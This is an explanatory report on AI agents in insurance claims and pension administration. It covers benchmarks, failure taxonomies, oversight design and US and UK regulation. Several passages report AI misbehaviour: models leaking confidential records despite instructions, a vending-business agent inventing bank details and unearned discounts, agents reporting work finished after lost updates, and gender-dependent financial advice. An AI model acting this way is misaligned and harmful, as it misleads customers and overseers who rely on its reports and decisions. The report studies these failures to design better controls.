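On confidentiality, none of the nine models refused more than 3% of the improper requests. The researchers then told the models explicitly to decline such requests:

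| | Refusals without the instruction | Refusals with it | Refusals with it, in a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 24.2% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 34.2% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 62.9% | 47.9% |

The instruction had a cost for some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on two ordinary customer-facing tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%.

Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The agents could only look things up, so the test also leaves out the damage an agent can do by changing a record. But even the most cautious model disclosed information, or at least failed to refuse, in more than a third of cases after an explicit instruction. A newer model may do far better, but an insurer would still be relying on the model's judgment to protect records that the database could withhold from the agent.

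### One error across a whole portfolio

A pension provider raises its pensions each year in line with inflation. This year's increase should be 2.3%, but an agent enters 3.2% in a shared table. The average pension is $1,500 a month, so pensioners get an average of $13.50 too much each month, which few will notice. With 12,000 pensioners, the provider overpays $162,000 a month.

When agents share a model, instructions and data, one error can affect every case, and comparing the agents' answers may not reveal it. People transpose digits too, but twelve clerks who each handled a thousand pensions would be unlikely to all make the same mistake.

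A volume limit can contain the damage. If the software pauses after the first 200 pensions until someone has compared them with a separate calculation, the error costs $2,700 a month. The limit should apply to the number of customers affected. A cap on the number of changes the agent makes would not have stopped it, because it changed only one number in one table.

Volume limits can't catch an error that affects ten customers a day. They also interrupt legitimate work, such as applying an annual increase to every pension or processing thousands of claims after a storm. Managers will be tempted to raise the limits at those times, when an error would do the most harm.

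Once someone finds the error, the provider needs a way to reverse it. In Lyu and colleagues' system, an agent can make a change only if the change comes with an action to undo it, such as restoring the previous value. That works well for the number in the table, but not for money that has already left the company or letters that pensioners have already read. Khan singles out payments and emails as effects that ordinary database recovery cannot undo.

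Restoring old records can also erase correct changes made since. Suppose 300 pensioners changed their bank details after the error. If the provider restores last month's database, it will send their next payments to the old accounts. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) describes an alternative in which agents revise only the decisions and effects the error touched. The software accepts the result only if it satisfies fixed rules, for example that each pension equals last year's amount plus the correct increase. This would preserve the new bank details, but the rules have to be right. The paper also leaves open how closely software should track what each agent has read.

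A company needs to know what happened before it can repair a mistake. *The Agentic Model Office* (Ramsay, 2025), published by the British professional body, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, describes an insurer designed to keep a record of what happened. Actuaries traditionally use "model office" to mean a complete representation of an insurer's business, from issuing policies to reporting its finances. Ramsay's version has two layers. The lower layer gives software access to all the company's data, rules and calculations through controlled interfaces. The upper layer is a network of specialist agents that use those interfaces.

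Each change to the company's models has a time, an author and a reason. Agents must give their assumptions, data sources, a plain-language justification and a link to the full log. People and auditors can replay the work. In the pension example, someone could see when 3.2% entered the table, which document the agent cited, and which payments used the figure. Ramsay also wants limited permissions for each role and human approval of high-impact changes.

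Replaying a decision is harder with a language model than with a spreadsheet, because the model may give a different answer the second time. The log therefore has to keep the model's original output as well as its inputs. The log will also be incomplete if people make decisions outside the logged system. Ramsay describes insurers whose staff rely on emails with undocumented overrides and on spreadsheets in folders with names like "temp_new_v2".

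One of Ramsay's examples shows why a good log is not enough. A regulator publishes tougher stress tests for how insurers would cope with changes in interest rates. One agent works out what the insurer's models now need, another changes the code, and a third reviews the tests. The first agent then approves the changes and runs the full model, and a person reviews the report at the end. If the first agent has misread the regulator's document, the code and the tests may both repeat the mistake, and everything will pass. The log would help an actuary trace the mistake only once she suspected one. It would be safer for a person to approve the requirements before any agent used them.

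Ramsay calls the Agentic Model Office a thought experiment and reports no tests of it. He also thought the models of 2025 were not ready to carry out significant tasks safely on their own. His proposal is more useful as a list of what an insurer should be able to reconstruct than as evidence that agents would work well in such a company.

### What has gone wrong so far

Most of the research on failures among groups of agents comes from programming and other test tasks. The best-known classification of these failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from 2025. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor*, MAST sorts 1,642 records of agents at work, from seven software frameworks, into 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result.

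Drawing on this and related research, Yang and colleagues report failure rates between 41% and 86.7% on popular tests. They attribute 36.9% of failures to agents working at cross purposes. These tests used earlier models, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a current claims system would fail.

Researchers also disagree about how many of these failures involve shared data. Yang and colleagues attribute failures where agents work at cross-purposes to stale reads and inconsistent records. Khan thinks that such taxonomies largely miss these data faults, because the usual tests rarely make agents compete for the same records. Khan's view seems more plausible, since an agent can misunderstand another agent's message even when every record is up to date. But Khan doesn't have a general failure rate either. Agents acted on stale information in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions on three tasks,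 and Khan had designed the tasks with the lowest and highest rates to produce those results.

Yang and colleagues cite a newer programming test in which a group of agents sharing a workspace completed 55.5% of tasks, slightly fewer than a single agent (57.2%). When each agent had its own copy and the software checked the copies before merging them, the group completed 63.3%. Insurers can use this method for drafts and calculations, but not for Ruth's savings, because agents with separate copies of her balance would still be drawing on the same money.

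*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a more recent taxonomy, covers only discussions among agents that ended in a wrong answer. Engineers can use it to recognise a failure early, but not to estimate how often failures happen. The paper also warns that someone could use superficial monitoring to make an unreliable system look trustworthy.

A few failures in actual use have been documented. The fault in deer-flow was in software people were already using, and Lovable's reversed login check shipped in more than 170 applications. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic let one of its models run a small vending business in an office for a month. Ramsay recounts that the agent invented bank details, set wrong prices and gave customers discounts they had not earned. At a pension provider, an invented account number could have sent someone's savings to a stranger.

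None of these cases comes from an insurer or a pension provider. That is weak reassurance, because most insurers are still testing agents, often in roles where the agent cannot change important records. Companies also have little reason to publish their mistakes, and some may not know about them, since a lost update produces no error message and both agents report that they have finished.

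## How retirement decisions change the division of work

Savers often make their own retirement decisions, and nobody is well placed to object if they are wrong, whereas in most insurance decisions the company decides and the customer can object. A saver may make an irreversible choice at 62 and not find out until 85 whether it was a good one.

Retirement decisions are awkward for all three views. A person already makes the consequential decision, as the first view requires, but that person is the saver, who may know far less about pensions than a claims handler knows about claims. If agents are to decide routine cases and refer doubtful ones, somebody has to know how often they are wrong, which is hard to measure when the results of advice take twenty years to appear. Monitoring across many cases is similarly difficult because, although a second handler can re-decide a closed claim, two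 good advisers may reasonably disagree about when a particular saver should stop work.

Retirement advice also has no opposing party. When an insurer stops someone's benefit, that person has a strong reason to look for a mistake, but a saver who likes the bad advice she gets does not, and her adviser may profit from it. An adviser who charges 1% a year earns $3,000 annually if a client moves a $300,000 pension into an account he manages, and nothing if she leaves it where it is.

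### Administration and advice

Administration and advice need different treatment, because administrators apply a plan's rules while advisers help people choose among the options that the rules allow.

| Decision | Who decides | Is there a right answer? | When a mistake appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility for a pension | The administrator | Yes, in the plan's rules and work records | At the first payment, or years later |
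| A loan or withdrawal | The member asks; the administrator applies the limits | Mostly | Within weeks, or at tax time |
| A change of beneficiary | The member | Yes, what she meant | After her death |
| When to claim a state pension | The saver | Rarely | Perhaps 20 years later |
| How fast to spend savings | The saver | Rarely | When money runs short, or never |
| Whether to buy an annuity or move a pension | The saver | Rarely | In old age |

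Most of the controls that suit insurance claims also suit retirement administration, including holds on money that the plan has already promised. A mistake in a change of beneficiary can be hard to correct, even though the job looks like the simplest in the table because the agent only replaces one name with another. If the agent records the wrong sister, nobody may notice until the member has died, and only she could have said which sister she meant. A letter confirming the change costs almost nothing and gives her a chance to correct it. Sending it to her old address as well as any new one also protects her if a thief has changed the address on file.

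### Questions with a right answer

Most withdrawals from a retirement account affect the saver's tax. Tax is among the easiest parts of retirement work to test, because researchers can check a tax return against a correct one. *TaxCalcBench* (2025), a test by the company Column Tax, found that models of the time used the wrong tax tables, made calculation errors and misjudged eligibility.

Newer models still struggle when they work alone. *Law and Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) used 51 American tax returns from that test, which accountants had written. GPT-6 completed 38% of the returns fully correctly, and 66% when it could search the web.

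The researchers then had each model write a program to fill in returns, instead of filling them in itself. The model worked from the official forms and instructions and wrote a separate function for each box on a form. The researchers ran the program on other returns with known answers, and the model rewrote the function for any box that came out wrong. After the last correction, the researchers froze the program and tested it on the accountants' returns.

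| Returns fully correct | Model alone | With web search | Program written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 72.5% |

The percentages fit 50 returns for the models and 40 for the programs, so the two were probably not tested on exactly the same set of returns. A simpler way of correcting the program, which doesn't point the model to individual boxes, also got GPT-6 to 100% and worked better for both Claude models (95% and 92.5%).

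A pension administrator could similarly use a language model to turn the plan's rules into code that people test and approve before it calculates anyone's pension. People would then review one program instead of thousands of calculations, but a mistake that testing missed would affect every member it applied to. Han and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on a set of test returns doesn't prove a program correct for every possible taxpayer.

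Real savers also leave things out. DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a benchmark from Columbia University, withholds some facts in each of its 55 invented cases. The agent can get them only by asking a simulated taxpayer, who answers only the question asked. Of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5 most often got every checked field right (64.0% of cases), and Claude Fable 5.1 most often reached the right final result (81.8%). Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was 5.2 times its average, and errors there matter more for an elderly client with large medical bills.

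Members of the public mostly use cheaper tools than these. The British consumer organisation Which? asked five free chatbots 15 common questions about pensions, tax, mortgages and other money matters. It marked their answers for accuracy, and the chatbots' average marks ranged from 58% to 67%. ChatGPT directed people looking for a lost pension to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. Google fairly objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample.

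In an earlier test, reported by TechRound, Which? asked chatbots a question about ISAs, which are British tax-free savings accounts, and deliberately gave the yearly allowance as £25,000 instead of £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot answered without correcting the figure. This kind of error is worrying in retirement advice because a saver who has misunderstood a rule will repeat the mistake in her question.

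It is hard to say whether human advisers would have done better, since these tests did not score them on the same questions. Aon, a consultancy that works with pension schemes, made a more direct comparison in early 2026. *Aon research points to ‘mixed’ results on AI investment advice* (Marchant, 2026) reports that Aon gave GPT 5.1 real members' retirement cases and compared its answers with the advice those members had received. Some explanations were clear, but Aon also found wrong calculations, inconsistent recommendations and speculation presented as fact. The article gives no error rate, and Aon has a commercial interest in people wanting human help. The comparison also can't identify cases where the human adviser was wrong.

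### Advice without a right answer

Simulation is one way to avoid the twenty-year wait. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write the messages they would send to a language model about their finances. The researchers then simulated people's lives year by year, sent GPT-5.2 the messages along with the simulated person's current figures, and assumed that the person followed the answer.

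By the standards of economic theory, GPT-5.2's advice was better than what most people do on their own. It led nearly everyone to hold diversified share funds, to hold fewer shares after 45, and to build up savings. The advice was weaker on retirement itself, where it often recommended a fixed withdrawal rule, and people who followed it spent their savings too slowly. Complaints are unlikely to reveal this error, because someone who dies with $200,000 she could have spent on heating and travel never learns that the advice was too cautious.

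The advice also depended on what people wrote. According to MIT Sloan, a typical saver might ask only where to invest $50, with another $25 each month. A detailed message that set out the person's finances and mentioned planning over a lifetime led to advice that kept spending steadier. Messages from men, from people who understood finance and from people who had used AI for money questions each led to about 5% more wealth at age 60. About two-thirds of the gap between men and women in recommended diversified shares came from differences in what they wrote. The rest arose because GPT-5.2 gave different advice on identical messages depending on whether they were labelled "man" or "woman".

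An agent could reduce some of these differences by asking every saver the same questions, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give the answers. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) cites earlier research in which models' advice responded to a saver's stated risk tolerance about three times as strongly as human advisers' did. People state different risk tolerances on different days, depending on their mood or what they read that morning. In a scripted test, a clarifying question removed nearly all of the resulting change in advice when the saver corrected her answer, and the advice still changed when she confirmed she had changed her mind.

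If savers judged each recommendation well, making the final choice would protect them from bad advice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions responded to AI recommendations. Participants divided a hypothetical balance among eleven products, saw a randomly assigned cautious or aggressive recommendation, and could then change their choice.

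Participants' final portfolios differed by about 37% as much as the two recommendations did. Those who saw the aggressive recommendation took more risk, but which recommendation they saw had no detectable effect on their expected return per unit of risk. A short explanation of the recommendation had no detectable effect on how closely they followed it. Having savers approve the advice seems to weaken its influence more than it checks its quality. The recommendations came from 2024 models, though people's habits probably change more slowly than the software.

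### What providers have put into use

The clearest examples of AI in retirement advice are tools that provide information. Luke Delorme, a financial planner, writes in the Center for Retirement Research's *How Will AI Affect Financial Planning for Retirement?* that some advisers use AI to take meeting notes and list follow-up tasks. He thinks it is not yet common for tools to combine a client's accounts, tax return and past conversations to suggest which account to draw from. A 2026 essay from the Society of Actuaries Research Institute proposes that AI draft reports for pension clients and that professionals verify them.

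General chatbots already give financial recommendations, whether or not their makers intend them to. Choukhmane and colleagues cite 2025 surveys in which about half of adults in the United States and Britain said they used such tools for financial guidance. OpenAI told the consumer group Which? that ChatGPT is no substitute for a licensed adviser.

Some software also acts, such as robo-advisers, which manage portfolios based on a short online questionnaire. These are specialised products that don't depend on a language model to choose the next step. There seems to be no public account of a pension fund, or of a recordkeeper (a firm that keeps the accounts of workplace plans), letting a language-model agent pay benefits by itself, though some may be testing this privately.

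### When American law treats advice as fiduciary

In the United States, the duties of someone who advises on a workplace pension depend largely on whether she is a fiduciary under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) of 1974, which covers most private workplace plans. Under a regulation from 1975, a person who receives a fee for investment advice is a fiduciary only if she meets all five parts of a test:

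- She advises on the value of investments, or on whether to buy, sell or hold them.
- She does so regularly.
- She and the client have an agreement or understanding that she will.
- They understand that the advice will be a primary basis for the client's investment decisions.
- She tailors the advice to the client's particular needs.

In 2024 the Department of Labor adopted a broader definition of an investment advice fiduciary that would have covered more advice on rollovers (moving savings from a workplace plan into an individual account). The Groom Law Group's *DOL Rolls Back 2024 Fiduciary Rule* reports that two Texas courts vacated the rule in March 2026. The five-part test formally returned on 20 April, and the department has no current plans for a new rule, according to IFEBP's *DOL Vacates 2024 Definition of an Investment Advice Fiduciary* (2026).

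The requirement that advice be regular matters most when the advice is about a lump sum. Someone who advises a client once on moving $300,000 may not be a fiduciary, even though the move could be the largest financial decision of the client's life. Bloomberg Government's *401(k) Advisers See Clarity for Now in Fiduciary Rule Rollbacks* (2026) describes more than a decade of dispute about such one-time advice.

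An AI agent that a saver pays for and consults every month might fit the fiduciary test better than a human adviser she meets once. The fiduciary would presumably be the company behind the agent, but the company could argue that its terms tell customers not to rely on the agent's answers. The economist Andrew Lo, quoted in the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy's *How Accurate is AI Retirement Planning?*, says that AI, unlike a human adviser, has no legal duty to act in a client's best interest.

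### The exemption for certified computer models

ERISA provided for automated advice long before language models existed. A fiduciary who earns more when savers choose certain funds would normally break the law's rules on conflicts of interest. Section 408(g) allows the advice if the adviser's pay does not depend on what the saver chooses, or if the advice comes from a computer model that meets certain conditions (Department of Labor, *Investment Advice-Participants and Beneficiaries*, 2011).

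The Groom Law Group's *DOL Rules Implement PPA Investment Advice Exemption* (2012) explains that the model must apply generally accepted investment theories, be objective and consider all of the plan's investment options. The regulation (Legal Information Institute, *29 CFR § 2550.408g-1*) requires it to request the saver's age, time horizon, risk tolerance, current investments, other income and preferences. An independent expert must certify the model in writing before the adviser uses it. The expert must certify it again after any material modification, under a further condition reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller.

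The eCFR, the government's unofficial online edition of federal regulations, still lists this regulation, but the Department of Labor wrote it for more predictable software. A language model's answers can vary from run to run, and its maker may replace it within months. If each replacement counts as a material modification, the adviser will need a new certificate every time. In a more workable design, a certified model would calculate the recommendation, a language model would ask the questions and explain the answer, and ordinary code would prevent the language model from changing the figures.

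The exemption is also of limited use for the choices people face at 62, because it covers how to invest an account but not whether to give up a lifetime pension. According to the text in J. J. Keller, the model may even leave annuities out of its recommendation if the saver gets a general description of them.

### Targeted support in Britain

On 6 April 2026, Britain made it easier for firms to give suggestions that fall short of full personal advice. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) calls this targeted support. The FCA's *Supporting consumers' pensions and investment decisions* (2025) describes suggestions that firms design for groups of people with common characteristics.

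For example, a firm might define a group of people in their sixties who withdraw a tenth of their pension every year, and suggest that they withdraw less. The firm judges whether the suggestion suits the group when designing it, and does not repeat that judgment for each person, according to Investment International's *FCA confirms introduction of targeted support from spring 2026*. Customers can take complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

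The published descriptions don't seem to include separate terms for automation, but the structure suits software well because people decide in advance what to suggest to each group, and software only has to match a saver to a group. This is close to Knight's "human in command".

According to a summary on Mondaq, a firm should not make a suggestion if it knows, or ought to know, something that indicates the suggestion may be unsuitable. A firm will learn more of these things from an agent that talks freely with savers than from a web form with six questions. If a saver mentions that she has cancer, a suggestion to preserve her savings for her nineties may no longer suit her, and the agent should refer her to a person. The firm could avoid such referrals by giving her no chance to mention her illness, but that would be worse for her.

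It is too early to judge the results of targeted support. *'Slow start' expected for targeted support as rules go live* (Panayi, 2026) reports that only 19 firms were using the FCA's support service for prospective applicants in January.

### A lump sum or a pension for life

Joan is a fictional 62-year-old American widow. Her former employer's plan offers her either $300,000 now or $1,800 a month until she dies. The monthly payment never rises. She has to choose one and can't switch later.

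An agent can collect her work records, have ordinary software calculate both offers, and compare them. If Joan invests the lump sum and takes out $1,800 at the end of each month, the money will last for

n = −ln(1 − rL ÷ P) ÷ ln(1 + r) months

where L is the lump sum, P is the monthly payment and r is the monthly return after fees. Before tax, this gives:

| Yearly return after fees | Joan's age when the money runs out |
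|---|---|
| 2% | 78 |
| 4% | 82 |
| 6% | 91 |

The pension cannot run out in this way, but inflation reduces what it buys. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, $1,800 will buy in 20 years what about $1,100 buys now. The table also assumes a steady return, and a market crash in the first few years could empty the account much sooner. The agent can show Joan all of this in seconds, and can warn her that if she takes the $300,000 as cash, she will owe tax on most of it in one year.

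The agent cannot look up how healthy Joan feels, how long her parents lived, or whether she would sell everything in a panic if the market fell. It may not know about her debts or her other savings. Joan hasn't told anyone that her son wants $100,000 for his restaurant. The agent can ask about each of these, but only she can answer, and she may not answer the question about her son if he is sitting beside her.

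| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Calculate both offers | Ordinary software, using records the agent has collected; a separate calculation checks the amounts |
| Supply facts about health, money, family and pressure | Joan, in reply to the agent's questions |
| Compare the offers for different lifespans and returns | The agent, using fixed formulas |
| Choose | Joan |
| Check that she understands | A person, in a private call |
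| Wait two weeks, then ask again | The agent |
| Pay the lump sum or start the pension | Software, after rechecking her identity, bank details and latest answer |

The person who phones Joan should earn nothing from either choice. She could ask Joan to explain what happens under her choice if she lives to 95, if the market falls by a third next year, and if she dies next spring, rather than asking "Do you understand?", because Joan will say yes to that. If Joan explains that $300,000 "should last", the caller has found a misunderstanding that a signed form would not have revealed.

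If the plan instead had a second employee approve Joan's choice, that employee would see the same file and the same correct figures, and would have no good grounds for rejecting a choice Joan is entitled to make. If Joan waits, she may learn something that is not in the file. She might talk to a friend, get a test result from the hospital, or hear that her son has found another investor.

After two weeks, the agent asks Joan the main questions again without showing her earlier answers. If her answers and her choice are the same, the plan goes ahead. If they differ, a person phones her to find out whether her circumstances have changed or only her mood. This extends the clarifying question from *Same Person, Different Advice* to a decision that she can make only once.

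No experiment seems to have compared a waiting period with a second approval for pension choices, so the argument for waiting relies mostly on reasoning. American rules already do something similar by generally requiring a plan like Joan's to explain the options at least 30 days before payments begin, though members can waive most of that time.

Waiting also has drawbacks. The plan would have to keep the $300,000 offer open even if interest rates changed, and a member facing eviction would need a way to get her money sooner. A delay also would not correct an error in the offer. If the records show 22 years of service for Joan when she worked 24, she will spend the two weeks considering the wrong amount, so the plan has to check the records before it sends her the offer.

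## Who answers for a wrong decision

If a pension plan offers Joan too little because it lost the records of two years of her service, somebody must correct the offer and somebody must pay for the mistake. Companies often describe such work as a "shared responsibility" between people and AI. The phrase doesn't distinguish between doing a task, having authority to decide it, answering to a supervisor for the result, and paying for the harm. Software can do a task and have authority to decide it, but it can't answer to a supervisor or pay for the harm.

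### What software can share

Owen's claim for a burst pipe shows the difference. One agent failed to find his March premium, a second changed his policy to "lapsed", and a reviewer, whom we'll call Nadia, approved the refusal of his claim. Suppose the repair cost $8,000.

The agents did most of the task. They also had some authority, because the insurer had set up its systems to accept policy status changes from an agent. A company grants this kind of authority through permissions and can withdraw it in seconds. A change takes effect even if the agent doesn't understand the authority it has.

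A supervisor wants whoever answers for the refusal to explain it, accept criticism, and either act differently or face a penalty. If the supervisor asks the agent why it refused Owen, the model will generate new text, which may not match whatever produced the decision. The supervisor can't fine the agent or suspend its licence, and the loss from switching it off would fall on the insurer.

Software also owns nothing. An insurer could set aside $1 million to compensate victims of its AI agents' mistakes, which might be a good idea, but the money would still be the insurer's.

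Mary Block of Vermont, a member of the NAIC working group, said that using agents feels like supervising a "nonhuman employee", according to the NAIC minutes of August 2026. She would plan for an agent's failure much as a company plans for suddenly losing a key employee. The comparison is useful for planning, but it does not hold after a mistake, because an employee, unlike an agent, can refuse an instruction, testify about what her manager told her, and lose her job.

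| | Part in the task | Authority over Owen's claim | Answers to | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Read the file, change the status, draft the letter | Whatever the insurer's systems allow | Nobody | Nothing |
| Nadia | Checks the draft | Can approve or reject it | Her manager | Seldom, but she may lose her job |
| Insurer | Chooses the agents and the workload | All of it, including what it delegates | The state regulator | Owen's claim, and any penalty |
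| Vendor | Supplies and updates the software | None directly | The insurer, under their contract | What the contract or a court requires |
| Owen | Supplies the facts | Can dispute the refusal | Nobody | Any loss that nobody repays |

The insurer has the largest share in the table, as it should, because it decided to use the agents, set Nadia's workload, and keeps the savings. It is also the only party that can correct the rule that let an agent change a policy's status.

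Paying for harm isn't enough, though, because insurers mostly pay for the mistakes that customers dispute, and few customers dispute anything. A supervisor can examine refusals that nobody complained about, which is the main reason the duty to answer matters as well as the duty to pay.

### The American rules for insurers

American states regulate insurance, and the NAIC writes models that they can adopt. In 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI. Kathleen Birrane, then Maryland's insurance commissioner, called it "an interpretive bulletin" in InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*. It explains how existing law applies to AI and is neither a model law nor a regulation. Roughly half the states have adopted it, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*.

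The bulletin applies to decisions that AI makes or supports. According to the NAIC announcement, these decisions must comply with all insurance law, including unfair trade practices law, and regulators expect each insurer to have a written programme for governing AI. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), Wisconsin's insurance regulator, OCI, expects "decisions made and actions taken" with AI to comply with state and federal law. The reference to actions suits agents well, since an agent can do harm by changing a record before anyone has decided a claim.

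Under this approach, a person generally doesn't have to make the decision, but the insurer remains accountable for it however it was made. The NAIC repeated the point in March 2026, in a paper opposing federal laws that would override the states' rules. Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus* quotes its position that state insurance law applies whether the decisions come from "humans, algorithms, or third-party vendors". An insurer therefore can't defend Owen's refusal by saying that an agent changed the status.

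### What examiners ask

The effect of a rule that makes the insurer accountable depends on the regulator's ability to find out what happened. Twelve states have been testing a set of questions for this purpose since March 2026. The NAIC first called it the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and now calls it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Some states used it in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it to insurers as a separate questionnaire.

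Version 5.0 of NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* has four parts, which regulators can shorten or skip:

- Exhibit A counts the insurer's AI systems in each area of business, such as underwriting and claims. It has a separate column for generative and agentic models.
- Exhibit B covers governance. The insurer explains who runs its AI programme, what the board hears about it, and how it assesses an AI system's autonomy and whether anyone can reverse its actions.
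- Exhibit C covers high-risk models, including who built each one, whether the insurer can modify it, when someone last tested it, and whether any authority has taken action over it.
- Exhibit D lists the data behind the models, from income and medical records to aerial photographs.

For systems that directly affect customers, Exhibit B also includes questions about whether there is a human in the loop, whether volumes are high, how the insurer finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. The staffing question is useful because dismissing half the reviewers changes human review, even if the written procedure stays the same.

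Exhibit C sorts models into three types. "Automate" means that no person intervenes, "augment" means that the system suggests an answer to a person who decides, and "support" means that it supplies information without suggesting anything. Nadia's work counts as augmentation whether she spent two minutes or two hours on Owen's file, so an examiner can learn little from the label about who really decided.

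Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) reports that the supplement has regulators consider whether a reviewer has real authority to reverse, change or escalate a decision, and whether overrides actually happen. Regulators also consider whether the reviewer has the experience to evaluate the AI tool's performance, and whether the design of the review supports effective oversight. An insurer can demonstrate this with measures such as its override and escalation rates.

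These questions are much better than asking whether a human is in the loop. Their main weakness is that they rely on override rates, which reveal much less about reviewers than planted errors do.

Each insurer sets its own criteria for which models are high-risk, and version 7.0 limits the data questions in Exhibit D to those models. An insurer that rates its claims agent as moderate risk could avoid the most detailed questions, unless an examiner challenges the rating. Regulators also keep the answers confidential, which probably makes insurers more candid but means Owen will never see what his insurer told the state about its reviewers.

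The definition of harm is still in dispute. In version 5.0, an adverse outcome for a customer counted as harm only if it broke insurance standards. The newer definition drops that condition, and insurers worry that it will cover lawful decisions such as raising a premium. The broader definition seems better for an examination, because someone has to review a refusal to know whether it was lawful.

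The supplement is guidance for examiners and creates no new duty to have a person review anything. The working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's national meeting of 14–17 November 2026.

### Other supervisors, and what each rule demands

State bank supervisors have gone further on agents. In September 2026 their national organisation, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, released a framework for examining AI at banks and other financial firms. Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026) reports that the framework comes with guidance on agents and on third-party AI, and that firms should expect closer scrutiny of both. The framework also gives examiners sample questions, document request lists, and a guide to identifying high-risk uses. It doesn't govern insurers, but a company that owns both a bank and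 an insurer might reasonably use one set of controls for both.

In a January bulletin, Michigan's Department of Insurance and Financial Services said it expects financial service providers to have a written AI programme and to make decisions that are "not inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory". No firm could literally meet the "not inaccurate" standard, with or without AI, because every large office makes some mistakes. The department presumably wants firms to keep errors rare and correct them.

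In Europe, Imsirovic told the NAIC working group, EIOPA's recent work also calls for controls in proportion to the risk.

| Rule | What it demands |
|---|---|
| California and Arizona statutes on medical denials | A human decision |
| NAIC model bulletin | An accountable insurer |
| NAIC supplement, version 7.0 | No new duty, but examiners ask whether reviewers are able to intervene |
| Michigan's bulletin | An accountable firm with a written AI programme |
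| State bank supervisors' framework | An accountable firm, with closer examination of agents and vendors |
| ERISA's computer-model exemption and Britain's targeted support | An accountable firm, with people approving the model or the suggestions in advance |

Only the medical statutes require a human decision, and they cover a narrow group of cases. For most other decisions, an American insurer may choose how much to delegate to AI and has to defend that choice afterwards. This lets insurers look for arrangements that work, but it also makes a customer's protection depend heavily on whether anyone examines the insurer.

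### When the vendor's software is at fault

Most insurers will buy at least part of an AI agent from another company. According to Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance*, regulators still hold the insurer responsible for the technology, data and outside firms it uses. This helps Owen, who can claim from the company he has a contract with and doesn't have to work out which software supplier caused the error.

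The insurer may then try to recover the money from the vendor. Suppose a faulty update causes 2,000 wrongful refusals, which cost the insurer an average of $3,000 each to put right, or $6 million in total. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees of $500,000, the insurer bears at least $5.5 million. If twelve similar insurers use the same software, they lose a combined $72 million, and the vendor owes them no more than $6 million, which it may be unable to pay.

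Imsirovic warned about this kind of shared dependency. Each insurer sees only its own reliance on a vendor, but a single weakness can affect many companies at once. He suggested that an insurer ask whether it understands how the system behaves, whether it can test the system and intervene, and how hard the system would be to replace. An insurer that can't process claims without a vendor's agent will be slow to switch it off, even when it suspects a fault.

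Some of the answers depend on the contract. The insurer needs the right to test the software and to be notified of important updates, which Imsirovic said can be hard to obtain. Under version 7.0 of the supplement, examiners may ask how an insurer learns of changes and incidents at its vendors. This could help smaller insurers negotiate, because they can tell a vendor that their regulator may ask for the information.

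It will often be unclear who is at fault for a failure. The minutes describe a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which AI models attempted simulated cyberattacks. When the institute raised the models' computing budget from 10 million tokens to 100 million, the same models performed 59% better. An insurer can also change what an agent does by giving it more attempts, better tools or wider permissions. If the vendor tested an agent that could only read policies, and the insurer later let it change them, the vendor has a good argument that it was not at fault for Owen's refusal.

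The vendor has a weaker argument if it recommended the wider permissions, or if it knew that its model tended to treat missing payments as lapses and did not say so. Liability should depend on who could have prevented the failure at a reasonable cost, and when an agent fails, both companies often could have.

Congress has not settled how far the developers of the most advanced models should be liable. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that competing bills are unlikely to advance soon. Opponents of a liability shield argue that the prospect of paying makes developers careful. That seems right, but a developer whose contracts pass nearly all the cost to insurers already has much of the benefit of a shield.

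### A reviewer with two minutes

The insurer may also hold Nadia responsible. She would then be in Elish's "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system she barely controlled, which would protect the reputation of the company and its software.

Whether Nadia is in that position depends on what she could have done. She works seven hours a day and has two minutes for each case, so she handles 210 cases a day. She would have had to phone the billing department to discover that Owen had paid, which takes eight minutes. If she did this for one refusal in ten, the calls would take 168 minutes a day and leave her 1.2 minutes to read each file, so she would have to read all of them less carefully.

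The questions in version 7.0 lead to a mixed answer. Nadia has the formal authority to reject the agent's draft. But suppose each rejection requires a written explanation that takes six minutes, and her manager counts closed cases. The insurer is then discouraging her from using that authority, because each rejection means she closes three fewer cases toward her target.

She is well qualified to judge a claim after ten years of doing so. Nobody has taught her how the agents share information, so she doesn't know that the note and the policy status came from the same missing payment. The design of the review is the worst part, because the screen showed one guess as two pieces of evidence and she had no time to check either. Imsirovic's version of the test, which asks whether a reviewer has enough "information, time, and authority", fits her case better because it includes time.

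On these facts, blaming Nadia would be unfair and a poor way to prevent the next mistake. If the insurer dismisses her, her replacement will have the same screen and the same two minutes. The people who could have prevented the error are the manager who set the target and whoever allowed an agent to mark a policy as lapsed.

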